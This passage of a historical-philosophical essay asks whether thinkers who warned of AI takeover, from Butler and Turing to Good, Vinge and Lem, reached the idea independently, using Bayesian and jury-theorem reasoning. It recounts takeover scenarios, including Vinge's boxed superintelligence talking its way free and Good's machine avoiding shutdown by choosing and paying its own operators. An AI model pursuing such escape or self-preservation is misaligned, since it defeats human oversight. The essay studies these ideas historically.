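- If unsound: 0.7 × 0.00243 + 0.3 × 0.59049 = 0.17885.

| Chance of a shared source | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 89% |
| 10%, whether or not the argument is sound | 2.1 | 35% |
| 50%, whether or not the argument is sound | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70% if sound, 30% if unsound | 2.4 | 38% |

A single independent thinker would have given a likelihood ratio of 2 and raised confidence to 33 percent, so the five thinkers in the last case together provide only slightly stronger evidence than one. Almost all of that evidence comes from what they reveal about the source. Knowing only that the source exists would give a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

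Adding more thinkers who agree doesn't remove the problem of a shared source, and can make it worse. With a 10 percent chance of a shared source, three unanimous thinkers raise the reader's confidence from 20 percent to 41 percent, but five raise it only to 35 percent and ten only to 22 percent. Ten people are so unlikely to all agree independently that the reader should be almost certain they had a shared source. It is therefore worth finding out who had read whom. If a historian could show that the five thinkers had no shared source, the reader's confidence would rise from 35 percent to 89 percent. If he found a source that would have persuaded them whether or not the claim was true, it would fall back to 20 percent.

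The result also depends heavily on how well the thinkers can tell a sound argument from an unsound one. If they accept an unsound argument with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3, even five fully independent acceptances raise the reader's confidence only to 38 percent. We could estimate these probabilities for a mathematician's calculations from her past work, but nobody has a record of how often philosophers and statisticians accept unsound arguments about the distant future. The example also assumes that nobody else considered the argument. If others rejected it, we would have to count them too.

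### Would the cause have produced the belief anyway?

When something has led several people to the same belief, the example suggests asking whether it would have done so even if the belief were false. If it would have been just as likely to, the agreement it produced is not evidence for the belief. If it would have been less likely to exist or to persuade them, it is a truth-linked cause, and their agreement is about as strong as evidence as the cause itself.

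Suppose 200 people leave a building because the fire alarm is ringing. The alarm probably wouldn't be ringing without a fire, so a passer-by who sees them leave has good evidence that there is one. But that evidence is only as reliable as the alarm, so she would have learned nearly as much from seeing 50 people leave. If it is ten on a Tuesday, when the alarm always rings for a drill, she has learned almost nothing about whether there is a fire.

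It can be hard to see that a cause fails the test. People in many parts of the world once believed that the Sun went round the Earth. They can't all have copied the idea from one another, but they had all watched the Sun cross the sky. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe told Ludwig Wittgenstein that the belief was natural because it looks as if the Sun goes round the Earth. He asked her what it would have looked like if it had looked as if the Earth turned on its axis. It would have looked the same, so the observation that persuaded everyone was no evidence for their belief.

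A cause can pass the test without being an effect of the fact in question. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of jurors who learn that a murder defendant had bought cyanide. If anything, the purchase helped cause the murder, not the other way round. But people who poison someone are more likely to have bought poison than people who don't, so the jurors have a truth-linked reason to agree.

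A cause may also pass the test for one claim and fail it for another, so we have to apply the test to each claim in the AI risk argument separately. Butler and Turing both lived at a time when machines were improving quickly. If machines could never surpass people, we might expect some sign of a limit, so the progress they saw is at least weak evidence for claim (1). But the machines they knew would have improved in the same way whether or not future machines will have goals that people don't want. If this progress is why both men worried about losing control, their agreement is very little evidence for claim (3).

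The test is harder to apply when a claim couldn't have been false. It makes little sense to ask what schoolteachers would have taught if two and two had not been four. Children learn sums from teachers, but Kelly points out that this doesn't explain why the sums still seem true to them as adults, and it would be absurd to treat everybody's agreement about arithmetic as worthless. Part of the AI risk argument is like arithmetic, because whether some premises support a conclusion couldn't have turned out otherwise. For that part, we can ask instead whether the people who accept the argument reject similar arguments that are bad. If someone has accepted every prediction of catastrophe she ever heard, we learn nothing from her accepting this one.

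### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, then the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If three jurors are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. A large group can be reliable even if its members are barely better than chance. Matheson calculates that if each member is right 51 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 250 is right with probability 0.62, and in a group of 10,000 with probability 0.98. But if each member is right only 49 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 10,000 is almost certainly wrong.

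Some evidence suggests that crowds do well in practice. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, contestants could ask the studio audience or phone a friend. Kelly reports that the audience chose the right answer 91 percent of the time and the friend about 65 percent. The comparison isn't quite fair, because contestants decided which questions to give to whom. But the audience met Condorcet's condition fairly well, since its members didn't confer before voting.

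However, people who don't confer can still fail to be independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume otherwise. Voters who never meet may have heard the same witnesses, use the same language and concepts, or be sitting in the same heat, and any of these can push them towards the same answer. Suppose jurors tend to see the good in a defendant on sunny days. Even if we already know that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is shining, and so raises the probability that the next juror will vote to acquit.

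Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is to hold fixed everything the jurors share, including the evidence, the weather and the truth of the matter. One juror's verdict then no longer helps us predict another's, provided the jurors don't influence each other. But in some of these situations the evidence is misleading, perhaps because all the witnesses are lying. Dietrich and Spiekermann call such a problem "hard", meaning that each juror is more likely to be wrong than right about it, and call the others "easy". In their simplest model, each juror has the same probability of being right about every easy problem and of being wrong about every hard one.

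This changes Condorcet's conclusion. As the group grows, the majority becomes nearly certain to be right about the easy problems and wrong about the hard ones, so its overall chance of being right approaches the proportion of problems that are easy. Suppose 70 percent of problems are easy, and each person is right about easy problems 60 percent of the time and about hard ones 40 percent of the time. One person is right 54 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). The majority of a very large group is right about 70 percent of the time, and adding more people will not improve that.

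For the AI risk argument, this means that unanimous agreement among any number of thinkers could make us only about as confident as we are that the problem is easy, meaning that their shared evidence and concepts point the right way. Dietrich and Spiekermann think it reasonable to assume that most problems are easy. They argue that someone who was usually wrong would notice and start reversing her opinions. That may be true of weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained. But Butler and Turing never learned whether they were right about machines, so they could not correct themselves in this way.

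### Different routes to the same conclusion

If we worry that several people made the same error, the most useful additional evidence comes from someone who couldn't have made it. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw through a microscope that tiny particles from pollen grains kept jiggling in water. He suspected at first that they moved because they were alive. Looking at pollen from a hundred more plants would have shown the same motion without ruling this out. Instead he tried powdered glass and rock, and the particles still moved.

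Philosophers call this sort of checking robustness analysis. Michael Weisberg writes in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that modellers often rely on it and that its champions include the biologist Richard Levins and the philosopher William Wimsatt. Every model of an animal population simplifies something, so in a sense every such model is false. Levins called truth the intersection of independent lies, meaning that if several models simplify different things and all give the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of the simplifications.

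Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models is a strange way to confirm a claim about the world, because nobody has observed anything new. A biologist who derives the same prediction from five models still has only the data she started with. They thought the method works only in unusual circumstances. For instance, if we knew that one of the five models was true, we could safely believe whatever all five imply. But usually we don't know this, and the models may share a false assumption.

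One can reply by claiming less for the method. Weisberg and others hold that when models with the same core give the same result, we should be more confident that the core produces the result. This leaves open whether the core describes the real world. Similarly, if many people start from machines that plan skilfully for unwanted goals, and all conclude that people would lose control, we have some reason to think that the conclusion follows from that starting point, but much less reason to think that anybody will build such machines.

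In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach argues that a new route to a conclusion is different enough to be valuable if it helps rule out a rival explanation of the agreement we already have. Brown's glass was valuable because glass isn't alive, which helped rule out life as the cause of the motion he had seen in pollen. Other differences between glass and pollen didn't matter. Schupbach offers this account as an alternative to those that require the routes to be probabilistically independent, which he finds unsatisfactory. His account works most clearly for experiments, and Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that it has limits when the different routes are models. Thinkers who reason about future machines seem closer to modellers than to Brown, since they derive consequences from assumptions and can't observe the machines.

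Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) point out in *Robustness analysis* that finding a result is not robust can also be useful. If someone starts from slightly different assumptions and doesn't reach the conclusion, we may learn which assumption the others were relying on. Dmitri Gallow's objection about power, for example, may have done more to locate the weak point of claim (4) than another supporter would have done to strengthen it.

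We should ask which errors each of the people who separately came to fear machines could have made. Someone who argues from the machines' goals has a much weaker case if the orthogonality thesis is false. Someone who argues directly from the gap in intelligence, as a few of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* do, may not have this problem. If both conclude that people would lose control, a mistake about goals is a less likely explanation of their agreement. But both assume claim (1), that machines can surpass people in general ability, and if that is false, both are wrong.

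## Had the English-language thinkers read one another?

In the worked example, finding out whether five thinkers had a shared source could raise the reader's confidence to 89 percent or lower it to 20. We can do much of this checking for the English-language writers who appear most often in histories of AI risk, because several named their sources.

### How to tell borrowing from independence

The first thing to check is whether each writer could have seen the earlier texts. Around 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall read a paper called "Ye Machine" to a debating club in Cambridge. He imagined a machine with wheels for a brain. Bands between the wheels tightened whenever two of them turned together, so the machine could learn to associate one thing with another. Marshall thought that if such machines made others like themselves, those best at getting fuel would last longest, and natural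 selection would apply to them. According to Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, the paper did not appear in print until 1994, so hardly anyone outside the club could have got the idea from Marshall.

Marshall might have got the idea of evolving machines from Samuel Butler, whose first article on the subject came out in 1863. But Butler published it under a pseudonym in a New Zealand newspaper, and although he rewrote it for a small London paper two years later, Marshall is unlikely to have seen either version. The two men seem to have worked out separately that machines could evolve, though both drew on Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859). Only Butler went on to say that the machines might take over, since Marshall just wanted a model of how a mind learns.

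Dates can rule out borrowing but can't show that it happened. In 1879 the novelist George Eliot published a dialogue about machines that reproduce themselves while people degenerate, and Butler thought she had "cribbed" it from his novel *Erewhon*. She could have, since *Erewhon* had come out seven years earlier. But when someone asks Eliot's narrator where he found his ideas, he answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air", and Taylor and Dorin think the truth is more complicated than Butler supposed. Personal contact can't show borrowing either, because two people who worked in the same office may not have discussed these ideas.

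Textual scholars have a better method, which is to work out which scribe copied from which by looking for shared mistakes. They largely ignore the passages that two manuscripts both get right, since any two careful scribes will agree there. If two copies of a poem lack the same line, one scribe probably copied from the other, or both used a copy that had already lost it. But the mistake has to be unusual. When two nearby lines end in the same word, a tired scribe's eye easily jumps from the first to the second, so several scribes could lose the same line independently.

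Unusual mistakes and phrases can also show that one thinker had read another. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, listed *Erewhon* among his references but dated it 1865 instead of 1872, so a later author who also wrote 1865 would probably have taken the reference from him. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz wrote almost the same sentence, with "may depend" instead of "depends". Muehlhauser's timeline lists Lukasiewicz for the point that we can't predict much about what would follow such a machine, but Lukasiewicz had clearly read Good.

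Shared ordinary words are much weaker evidence that one writer had read another. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler promised readers thoughts that might "humble our pride", and Turing said in 1951 that we should "feel greatly humbled" if machines thought better than we do. Anyone who imagined machines surpassing us might have chosen that word.

### Butler's machines

Butler read the *Origin* soon after he arrived in New Zealand in 1859, and *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints a dialogue containing the first results of his study of Darwin. His 1863 article, written as a letter to the newspaper, applies the theory to machines. Butler argued that machines had improved far faster than any plant or animal, and that people were giving them more and more power to regulate themselves. If this continued, he reasoned, people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people. He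 expected the machines to treat us well, because they would need us to feed and repair them and to produce their offspring. But he pointed out that machines were already helping to make machines, and he recommended destroying them all.

In *Erewhon*, Butler explained why people would let machines advance so far. Building better machines is profitable, so people put enormous labour into it, and the machines live like parasites on our preference for material comfort. This doesn't require any machine to want anything. Butler therefore reached claim (5) from human greed and dependence, and his argument would hold even if the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence were both false.

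It is hard to say how much of this Butler believed. *Erewhon* is a satire, and in 1865 he wrote another newspaper piece, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly "drunken reflections"), which argued that machines are extensions of the human body and improve us. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that he was making fun of Darwin and described the chapters on machines as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a different book.

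On the other hand, Butler kept returning to the subject. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880) he recalled asking himself whether life might be just a very intricate mechanism and, if so, why machines shouldn't one day become complicated enough to count as alive. He seems to have taken this question seriously and used the machine takeover to dramatise it. His argument may still be good, but the rediscovery argument relies on people having been convinced by the reasoning, and Butler may not have been.

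### Was Turing joking?

Turing named his source when he said, in one of two talks he gave on BBC radio in 1951, that we should at some stage expect machines to take control, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". According to the introduction to *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*, he gave this talk on a discussion programme whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing's mother remembered that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and she thought it might have started him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

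Turing took the idea from Butler, but he checked that it made sense and added arguments of his own. Butler had argued from an analogy with living things, whereas Turing had designed a computer and could explain how one might learn, starting as a simple "child machine" that a teacher would correct. He also expected the machines to overtake us quickly because they wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. This is a version of claim (2) that doesn't involve machines designing better machines. He added nothing on claims (3) and (4), because he didn't discuss what goals the machines would have.

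Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant what he said about machines taking over. According to *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, an article on Oxford University Press's blog, he was satirising both the people who feared thinking machines and those who expected too much of them. He had told *The Times* in 1949 that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine, and the article treats his mention of *Erewhon* as a sign that he was also being ironic about the takeover. He called the prospect of machines superseding us "remote", and in 1952 he thought no computer would pass his test for thinking for at least 100 years. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot also finds "gentle mockery" in his remarks, though she thinks it has a serious edge. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud, "always with a smile, sometimes with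 a giggle".

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The article links the mention of *Erewhon* to a remark that the pig or the rat might supersede us, but Turing made them in different broadcasts. He called the danger "remote", but immediately added that it was "not astronomically remote" and was certainly something that could give us anxiety. He made much the same point, in writing or in public, every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests he wasn't only joking. A Cambridge friend, Denis Williams, wrote that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

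The talks may also be satire aimed at intellectuals who feared that machines would replace them. In 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that the new computer's "masters", the people who planned its work, might one day lose their jobs to it. He suspected they would protect themselves by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish". In 1951 he predicted great opposition from intellectuals who had the same fear. If the talks were satire, he may have been looking forward to these people's humiliation more than warning anybody about it.

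Turing almost certainly believed claim (1), which is consistent with all of these readings. He probably also thought that machines would take control if people built them, although he introduced the idea "for the sake of argument". His views are reasonable evidence for the loss of control in claim (5) but weak evidence for the "catastrophic results", since there is little sign that he expected a catastrophe.

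### Wiener and the wrong purpose

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener also knew Butler's work and had met Turing, so he had help in reaching his conclusion that machines might take control of mankind. Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision* traces his interest in machines to the Second World War, when he was helping to design an anti-aircraft cannon. This work led him and his colleagues to develop cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener complained that people had flatly contradicted Butler's prediction that machines might take control, and he thought the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer. He wrote in *Cybernetics* (1948) that he and Turing had discussed the fundamental ideas of the subject in England.

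But his reasoning owes little to either of them. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he had considered a machine for governing people and judged it too crude to take control by itself. He thought the real danger was that some people would use it to control others. By 1960 he was also worried about the machines themselves, and the main new evidence he described was that they had begun to learn. An IBM checkers program gave numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility. It went over past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer, even though it considered only the factors he had given it.

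Wiener concluded that we might be able to understand everything a machine does and still not understand it in time. He compared people in this situation to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who can't stand because he can't sense his body's position. In the same way, an off switch is no use to someone who learns too late that she should have pressed it.

The machine would then keep doing what we had told it to do, which might not be what we wanted. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise production. It might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory accident.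 Wiener advised checking beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This is close to claim (3), and much clearer than anything in Butler or Turing.

Wiener didn't need claim (1). He thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain was better than the machine. A machine could still be dangerous if it was faster than people at one important task. If machines can't surpass people in general ability, Butler's and Turing's arguments fail, but most of Wiener's argument still holds.

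He also wanted his warnings to spread. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes him as saying that he decided to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about the dangers of the new developments. His warnings spread widely enough that a writer on computers after about 1950 may have met the idea without reading any of his books.

### Good and the explosion

The statistician I. J. Good joined Turing as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, as organism.earth's *Irving John Good* recounts. Turing talked there about machines that could play chess and learn, so Good probably knew the general idea before either had published anything about it.

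The idea of an intelligence explosion was new, and it doesn't seem to have come from Turing. *History of AI Risk Thought* (pedrochaves et al.) suggests that Good built on the mathematician John von Neumann. In lectures of December 1949, von Neumann said that above a certain critical size, the process of machines making machines could become "explosive", with each machine producing others more complex than itself. Good wrote of an "explosion" in 1959. The shared word could be a sign of borrowing, but Good can't have read it in those lectures, which weren't printed until 1966. He could have read an earlier lecture, published in 1951, in which von Neumann said that sufficiently complicated automata might "construct higher entities". He could also have heard about the 1949 lectures from a colleague.

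Both men may have had nuclear physics in mind. Turing had compared the mind to an atomic pile in 1950. A neutron entering a small pile causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows. He asked whether ideas could do the same in a mind or a machine. After Hiroshima, anyone describing a process that feeds on itself might have called it an explosion. The word is therefore weak evidence that Good borrowed claim (2), which he may have reached by himself.

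Good became pessimistic only gradually. In 1959 he thought it important to give machines the aim of serving human beings, which at least allows that they might have some other aim. His paper that begins with "the survival of man" was hopeful. According to his note, reproduced in *Good 1964*, he wrote the first draft in April 1963, based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963.

By 1970 Good was explaining why switching off the power might not work. Turing had mentioned this remedy in 1951, though Good attributed it only to "some people". Good thought the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He assumed that the machine would want to stay switched on but didn't explain why, as claim (4) does. In 1998 he wrote of the first sentence of his famous paper that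 "survival" should perhaps be "extinction", because competition between countries would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Vinge, Moravec and the Extropians

After Good the borrowing is easier to trace. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge drew heavily on Good's intelligence explosion in his 1993 essay on the "singularity", and said more than Good had about the possible consequences, including human extinction. He added an argument that people could not keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over the years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

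It is harder to tell whether the roboticist Hans Moravec had read the others. In 1988 he wrote that machines merely as clever as people would have enormous advantages in competition with us and so threaten our existence. He still wanted to build them, because he thought a culture without them might not survive the next asteroid or deadly virus. His argument is closer to Butler's than to Good's, since it depends on competition and not on an intelligence explosion or on machines with unwanted goals. Muehlhauser quotes the argument but doesn't say where Moravec got it. It may have been his own, but Butler, Wiener and Good had all been in print for decades by 1988, and a roboticist could easily have heard of them.

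Much of the later discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 and attracted people who hoped that technology would transform human life. According to Muehlhauser, its members had hundreds of discussions, and Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed some of the ideas in their own publications. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early messages private, so historians can't easily find out who thought of what. But these writers clearly belonged to one conversation, so we can't count them as separate discoverers.

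Their readers can often be identified too, by the examples they use. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a machine that converts the Earth into a paperclip factory. The argument doesn't require paperclips, so an author who illustrates it with them almost certainly got the argument, directly or indirectly, from Bostrom and his circle.

Some members of this circle did check the argument before they accepted all of it. When Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, he aimed to build advanced AI, though he knew there were risks. Burden et al. describe how the institute later stopped trying to hasten such AI and turned to the safety problems it would pose. Yudkowsky accepted the argument even though it threatened his ambition, so his agreement is stronger evidence than that of somebody who had always disliked machines.

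Two established computer scientists who might seem to have come to the argument from outside had discussed it with others or read earlier versions of it. In 2008, Steve Omohundro published a derivation of what he called the basic AI drives, and Bostrom later developed it into instrumental convergence. In his acknowledgements, Omohundro thanks Yudkowsky and Goertzel, among others, for discussing the ideas with him. In the first edition of his well-known textbook, in 1995, Stuart Russell had asked what would happen if AI succeeded. He sets out his own case in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he quotes Turing's prediction and Wiener's sentence about purposes, and draws on Omohundro and Bostrom.

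### How many origins remain?

| Thinker | Claims made | Known sources | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler (1863, 1872) | (1), (5) | Darwin | High, but perhaps not sincere |
| Turing (1951) | (1), (5), a version of (2) | Butler | Low for (5), higher for (1) |
| Wiener (1960) | (3), (5) | Butler, conversation with Turing | High for (3), low for (5) |
| Good (1959–1970) | (1), (2), (5), a hint of (3) | Turing, perhaps von Neumann | Fairly high for (2), low for (1) |
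| Moravec (1988) | (1), (5) | Unclear | Unknown |
| Vinge (1993) | (1), (2), (5) | Good | Low |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | (1) to (5) | Vinge, Omohundro, the Extropians | Low |
| Omohundro (2008) | (3), (4) | Yudkowsky and Goertzel, among others | Partial for (4) |
| Russell (2019) | (1) to (5) | Turing, Wiener, Omohundro, Bostrom | Low |

Butler is the only one who clearly came up with the idea that machines could take control without having encountered it first, and he may not have believed it. Turing and Wiener both mentioned Butler, and Good knew Turing. The others, except possibly Moravec, had read some of these men or talked to people who had.

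If we count lines of reasoning instead, three have separate origins. Butler argued from evolution and dependence, Wiener from badly chosen purposes, and Good from machines that design better machines. Omohundro's argument may be a fourth.

We can't multiply likelihood ratios for these three as we did for the five thinkers in the worked example, because each makes a different claim. Good may be right that machines could improve themselves, but this doesn't make it any more likely that people will give them the wrong purpose. But no single mistake would refute all three. Even if Butler's comparison of machines with living species is as specious as he said it was, a bottle factory's owner could still go bankrupt, as Wiener warned, because the machines made more bottles than he could sell.

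## Did thinkers in other languages reach the idea on their own or through cybernetics?

The English-language writers gave us three separate lines of reasoning, or four if we count Omohundro's. Writers in other languages might add more, since someone working in Polish or Chinese was less likely to have read Butler or Good. But they could still have got the idea from cybernetics, which spread quickly beyond English. Wiener's book came out in October 1948, and by the end of December a French newspaper had printed a long article about it. So for each thinker we have to ask what he could have got from cybernetics and what he added.

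### What cybernetics supplied

Von Neumann (1949), in *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, a review of Wiener's book, described its subject as the reactions of "purposive mechanisms", artificial or living, to their surroundings. A simple example is a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting and acts to reduce the difference. Engineers call this feedback. Suppose the room is at 15 degrees, the setting is 20, and the heater closes half the gap each minute. The temperature rises to 17.5, then 18.75, then about 19.4. If someone opens a window, the gap widens and the heater responds, even though nothing in its design refers to windows.

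We can write one step of this as:

next temperature = temperature + k × (setting − temperature)

Here k measures how strongly the device reacts. Each step multiplies the remaining gap by (1 − k), so the gap shrinks as long as k is between 0 and 2. If k is 2.2, and the device can cool as well as heat, the temperature goes from 15 to 26, then 12.8, then 28.6, and the swings keep growing. Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, whom the lecture slides *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema* (2025) call the forgotten co-founder of cybernetics, thought some patients' tremors had a similar cause.

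The thermostat has a purpose in a modest sense that doesn't require it to think or want anything, and it pursues exactly the purpose somebody gave it. If the owner hangs the thermometer above a hot lamp, the thermostat will hold the thermometer at 20 degrees while the room freezes, even though nothing in it is broken. Anyone who understands this can reach a version of claim (3), that a machine's goals may not be the ones people want, by replacing the temperature with the output of a factory. A reader of Wiener therefore needed little further reasoning to arrive at this claim.

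### How the books travelled

The book originated in France. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, recounts that Wiener met Enrique Freymann, of the Paris publisher Hermann, in the spring of 1947 and agreed to write a general account of his ideas, which he had always refused to do before. He wrote it that summer in Mexico. MIT's press objected when it learned of this, and the two publishers agreed to publish the book jointly. It was reprinted five times in six months. According to *Cybernetyczne przygody Stanislawa Lema*, Wiener later admitted that it was full of flaws and obvious errors.

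The text was in English, but French readers took to it quickly. In 1950 a young engineer, Robert Vallée, founded the first learned society for cybernetics, and in 1951 Wiener attended a large congress in Paris on calculating machines and human thought. Triclot writes that by 1956, when the first international congress of cybernetics met in Namur, the subject was established in the French-speaking world and already declining in the United States.

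Cybernetics took longer to spread elsewhere. The French communist press attacked it as an American mystification, and Soviet writers made similar attacks until after Stalin's death. A Russian translation of *Cybernetics* appeared in 1958, a German one in 1963 and a Chinese one in the early 1960s. In Poland, the novelist Stanisław Lem took up the subject before a translation appeared. Majewski (2019), in *Excerpts from Between an Animal and a Machine*, describes how Lem used the terminology of cybernetics in his *Dialogues* (1957) to build a theory of society.

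Shared vocabulary can be misleading evidence of influence, as the word "cybernetics" shows. The physicist André-Marie Ampère introduced it in 1834 as a name for the science of government, and Wiener coined it again without knowing this. Both men took it from the Greek for a ship's pilot. If we had only the two texts, their use of the same rare word for a science of control would look like good evidence that Wiener had read Ampère.

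### Dubarle's machine for governing

Dominique Dubarle was a Dominican friar who, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, had trained in mathematical logic. He wrote in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948 that the first great substitutes for the human brain had just appeared. He thought this probably mattered more than atomic energy. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints the article in full.

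He could hardly have judged from experience, since there was no computer in France and barely one in the world. Triclot infers what he had read from the kinds of machine he listed. A device that reads print aloud to the blind, one that predicts an aircraft's future position, and a chess player all appear in *Cybernetics*. A machine that searches libraries and one that runs an office such as the postal cheque service come from an article that Louis Couffignal, a French designer of calculating machines, had published that February. This is the textual scholar's method again, and it leaves little doubt that he took the examples from these sources, because an author who thought of five examples by himself would be unlikely to choose these.

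The machine for governing, however, was Dubarle's own extrapolation. He imagined a device that collects information about production, markets and opinion, predicts how people will react to each possible measure, and picks the best one. Von Neumann had shown how to treat conflicts as games, and Dubarle reasoned that a state with such a machine would be the shrewdest player in every game at once. The state could, just by playing well and without violence, leave every other player a choice between cooperating with its plan and almost immediate ruin.

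Dubarle then raised the difficulty that people change their behavior when they see what the machine has done, so the rules of the game change during play. The pollster George Gallup had just wrongly predicted that Harry Truman would lose the American presidential election. As far as Dubarle could tell, the predictions would be stable only if most people either didn't know what was going on, so that informed players could exploit them, or were willing to leave everything to a few leaders. A ruler who wanted the machine to work would therefore have a reason to keep people ignorant or obedient. Dubarle feared a world city in which deliberate injustice was the only way to make the masses statistically happy, and which would be "worse than hell" for anyone who saw it clearly.

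This is an argument for a catastrophic loss of control, but it isn't the AI risk argument, because most people lose control to the state and the machine does what its owners want. Dubarle believed machines already outdid the brain at some tasks, which is part of claim (1). He mentioned that a fault in the program might send a machine into a kind of madness, but he assumed somebody would then fix it. He said nothing about machines improving themselves or needing resources.

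Dubarle influenced Wiener in turn. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener discussed the governing machine from Dubarle's article, and his fear of the people who would use it is close to Dubarle's conclusion. We can't count them as having noticed the danger independently, because each had read the other.

Dubarle's alarm soon faded. In September 1950 the magazine *Esprit* devoted an issue to cybernetics. Its editor, Albert Béguin, discussed the 1948 article and warned of an inhuman city governed by calculation. Dubarle, writing in the same issue, said that the means for a scientifically efficient government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it. He had become less impressed by the machines but hadn't found a mistake in his argument, so his change of mind counts more against his earlier sense of urgency than against his reasoning.

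The phrase reappeared after he had lost interest in it. In October 1980 *Le Monde* published "Machines for governing?" by Lucien Kalfon, a former student of the French school of administration. He reported that the average French person appeared in two hundred files and that the country was creating 120,000 automated files a year. Kalfon thought a machine could do anything except scheme. He argued that people always choose the questions it answers, and that the danger is that officials will hide behind its supposed infallibility. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group of French critics of technology, saw the articles of 1948 and 1980 and the health passes of 2021 as three points on one trajectory. But two articles in the same newspaper that share an unusual phrase are more likely to be part of one discussion than to be independent discoveries.

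Moatti (2017), in *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, finds a striking resemblance between the philosopher Cynthia Fleury's complaint in 2014 about a new dogma of "probabilism" and Dubarle's remark that probabilistic thinking would replace exact thinking. Fleury may have reached this idea independently, by looking at the computers of her own time. But the worry she shares with Dubarle is about how people make decisions, and one can hold it without expecting machines to escape anyone's control.

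### Lem's regulator

In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), Lem denied that machines would rise against us. He called the idea an old satanic myth and wrote that "no Intelligence Amplifier will turn into an Electronic Antichrist". He thought people who feared a revolt were imagining machines as human. But he then described in detail how a machine nothing like a human could take control of a society from its members.

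Lem accepted claim (1). A machine tool can multiply a worker's strength a hundredfold, and Lem thought intelligence could equally be multiplied by a hundred, giving an IQ of 10,000. He credited this idea of an intelligence amplifier to the British cyberneticist Ross Ashby. If an engineer had to write out everything the machine would do, the program would limit how clever the machine could be. To avoid this limit, Lem proposed building a "black box", a device that gives the right outputs although nobody knows how. As a first step, he described an experiment in which single-celled animals ate powdered iron with their food, so that a magnet could steer them.

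Lem also had the ingredients of claim (2), but he reached a different conclusion than Good, who was drafting his paper on the ultraintelligent machine at about the same time. Lem observed that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years and the number of discoveries only every thirty. Over thirty years, there would be eight times as many scientists making discoveries only twice as fast, so each discovery would take four times as many people. Before long the world would run out of people to train. Lem thought artificial scientists could postpone this crisis but not prevent it, because their number couldn't grow indefinitely either. He believed intelligence amplifiers would quickly leave human scientists behind, but he expected a real escape to require a new way of getting information from nature, rather than machines that design better machines.

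Lem's argument about control starts from a proposal by the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer for an automatic "brain" that would keep a steel mill running smoothly despite changes in prices, supplies or demand. Beer modelled it on a living organism, and Lem pointed out that an organism's only standard of value is its own survival. Beer left it to a board of owners to decide such questions as whether the mill should destroy its competitors, or become a plastics factory if nobody needed steel any more. Lem answered that if the brain must refer every important decision to the board, the mill doesn't regulate itself. If it can decide alone, it may run the mill so well that it bankrupts every rival and wrecks the country's economy. Adding labour laws to its program might protect the workers but shift the harm to competitors or foreign producers.

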